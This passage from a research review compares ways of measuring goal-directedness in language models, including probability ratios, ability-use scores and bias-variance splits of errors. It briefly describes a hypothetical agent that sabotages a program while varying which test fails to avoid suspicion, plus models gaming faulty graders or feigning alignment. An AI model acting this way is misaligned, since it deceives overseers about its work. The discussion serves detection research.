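Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure that they hoped would be easier to compute. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to choose a reward function at random and find a policy that is optimal for it. The other is to choose a policy at random from all those possible. Their measure is

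goal-directedness = chance of getting this policy by the first method / chance of getting it by the second

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Choosing a policy at random therefore produces any particular one about once in a million tries. If solving random reward functions produces a certain policy once in 10,000 tries, that is about 105 times as often, and this ratio is the policy's goal-directedness.

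Nobody can try every reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on policies from both methods. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from a reward function, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In random worlds of the size above, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and tended to move to states that offered more options.

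They also compare *sparse* rewards, which are zero in almost every state, with rewards spread over every state. An agent usually has to look further ahead to earn a sparse reward, so a policy that fits one is better evidence of planning. But each non-zero reward could come from a different goal. In that case, a high score would show that the policy looks ahead, but not how many goals it has.

To test the idea on a language model, Xu and Rivera trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (piece of text) in an answer, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. A classifier that read the models' activations could usually rank the versions by how dense their training signal was, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the density of the signal leaves a detectable trace. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because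 all the versions were learning to predict text.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A model might do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by measuring the abilities on their own first:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

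In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. They then use these errors in a simulation to calculate how tall the towers should be if the model measured equally well during the full task.

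Two of four blocks, chosen at random, make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring ability should let it reach 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. The 0.2 cm between 16.8 cm and the maximum doesn't lower the score, because it was beyond the model's ability.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for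 it" helped, but it still didn't use its abilities fully.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about each model, though it is less clear what. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and these aims would compete with careful measuring. A low score could therefore be a sign of several learned goals, but a model that lost track of the task would also score low.

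A high score doesn't show that the goal is the model's own, since the researchers tested only goals they had put in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that success becomes weaker evidence of alignment as models improve. A capable system with other aims may do what people ask because doing so is useful to it.

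### Splitting mistakes into consistent and random parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at failures instead. If a model pursues the wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time, whereas a model with no stable goal should fail in different ways. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

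Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a value of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on tasks that included science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In all of these, a larger share of the models' error was random on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

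Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. They split each model's attempts into those longer than usual and those shorter than usual. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more random.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, had errors that were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors of both kinds, but on the hard questions consistent errors (bias) fell faster than random ones (variance).

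Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They suggest that variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. One correction is to average several answers, which reduced the variance of o4-mini's answers in proportion to the number averaged. An agent can't average its attempts once it has taken an action such as sending an email or deleting a file.

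### What random mistakes can hide

Applying the formula for software repairs to a single pass-or-fail test of a model's code shows why a rise in error-incoherence is easy to misread.

| How often the code passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

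On any single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that improves from 50% to 90% therefore scores as more incoherent, although its variance has fallen by almost two thirds. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors overall while a higher share of them are random. This makes it risky to infer from that share alone that better models behave more erratically.

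The table doesn't explain the result of comparing longer and shorter attempts, since those were about equally accurate. But longer reasoning may not cause the inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it is already unsure. When the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made models inconsistent, we would expect the share to rise.

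A consistent goal can still produce varied mistakes. An agent that wants to sabotage a program might break one of the program's ten tests on each attempt, chosen at random to avoid suspicion. Each test would then pass 90% of the time, so its error-incoherence would be 90%, even though the agent sabotages the program every time. Researchers could detect the sabotage with the same measure if they recorded whether any test failed, because that result never varies. As with MacDermott's formula, the answer depends on what researchers choose to measure. A consistent mistake also doesn't always come from a wrong goal, because a false belief produces the same wrong answer each time.

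A set of stable proxies would mostly show up as bias, because a model would pursue the same proxy each time it faced the same task. But two closely matched proxies could look like noise. In shard theory's small model of a baby, for example, a record of the baby's choices alone would show a good deal of variance, even if her shards and surroundings stayed the same.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, which the researchers take to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the networks had only copied a program that made no mistakes, so they had no practice at recovering from their own. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because an agent must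 continue from wherever its last action left it. The researchers also measured variance across different starting points rather than across repeated attempts from the same one.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Of all the ways a complicated system could behave, only a vanishingly small fraction optimise one fixed objective. The same is true of adding numbers correctly, yet training produces systems that do it, so what matters is which systems training tends to reach. They accept that their tasks had well-specified targets, and expect consistent errors to dominate where the training objective is wrong. Models that learn to satisfy a faulty grader would be an example.

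### Separating reinforcement from pretraining

None of these experiments isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Mazeika and colleagues compared finished chat models of different sizes and suspected that the models' preferences were converging because their pretraining data was similar. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, without reinforcement learning, to copy the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so imitation alone can give a model a new set of consistent preferences.

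The other measures have the same limitation. MacDermott and colleagues calculated their agents' policies directly instead of training the agents. Everitt and colleagues tried some models trained to reason at length, but had to exclude them because their outputs often included made-up results of the models' actions. Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models, which get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, but did not compare them with the same models before that training.

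In a better experiment, researchers would save copies of one model before and after reinforcement learning, as Højmark and colleagues did at several points in o3's training. They could ask each copy to choose between the same outcomes in several contexts, with real consequences for the task. They would fit one ranking to all the contexts and a separate ranking to each, then test both on new choices. The invented figures below show how one might read the results.

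| Copy of the model | Accuracy with one ranking | Accuracy with a ranking for each context |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 80% | 81% |
| After, if its preferences became more unified | 92% | 93% |
| After, if they came to depend more on context | 80% | 93% |
| After, if its choices became noisier | 65% | 66% |

A third copy should receive the same amount of extra training by imitation, since any further training might change a model's preferences. Even then, the second row would fit both a single goal and many goals with fixed exchange rates. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell those apart. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could read fitted utilities from the activations of larger models, but nobody has shown whether those utilities come from one source or several. An edit that removed a model's preferences about one kind of outcome but left its other trade-offs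 intact would be evidence of separate goals.
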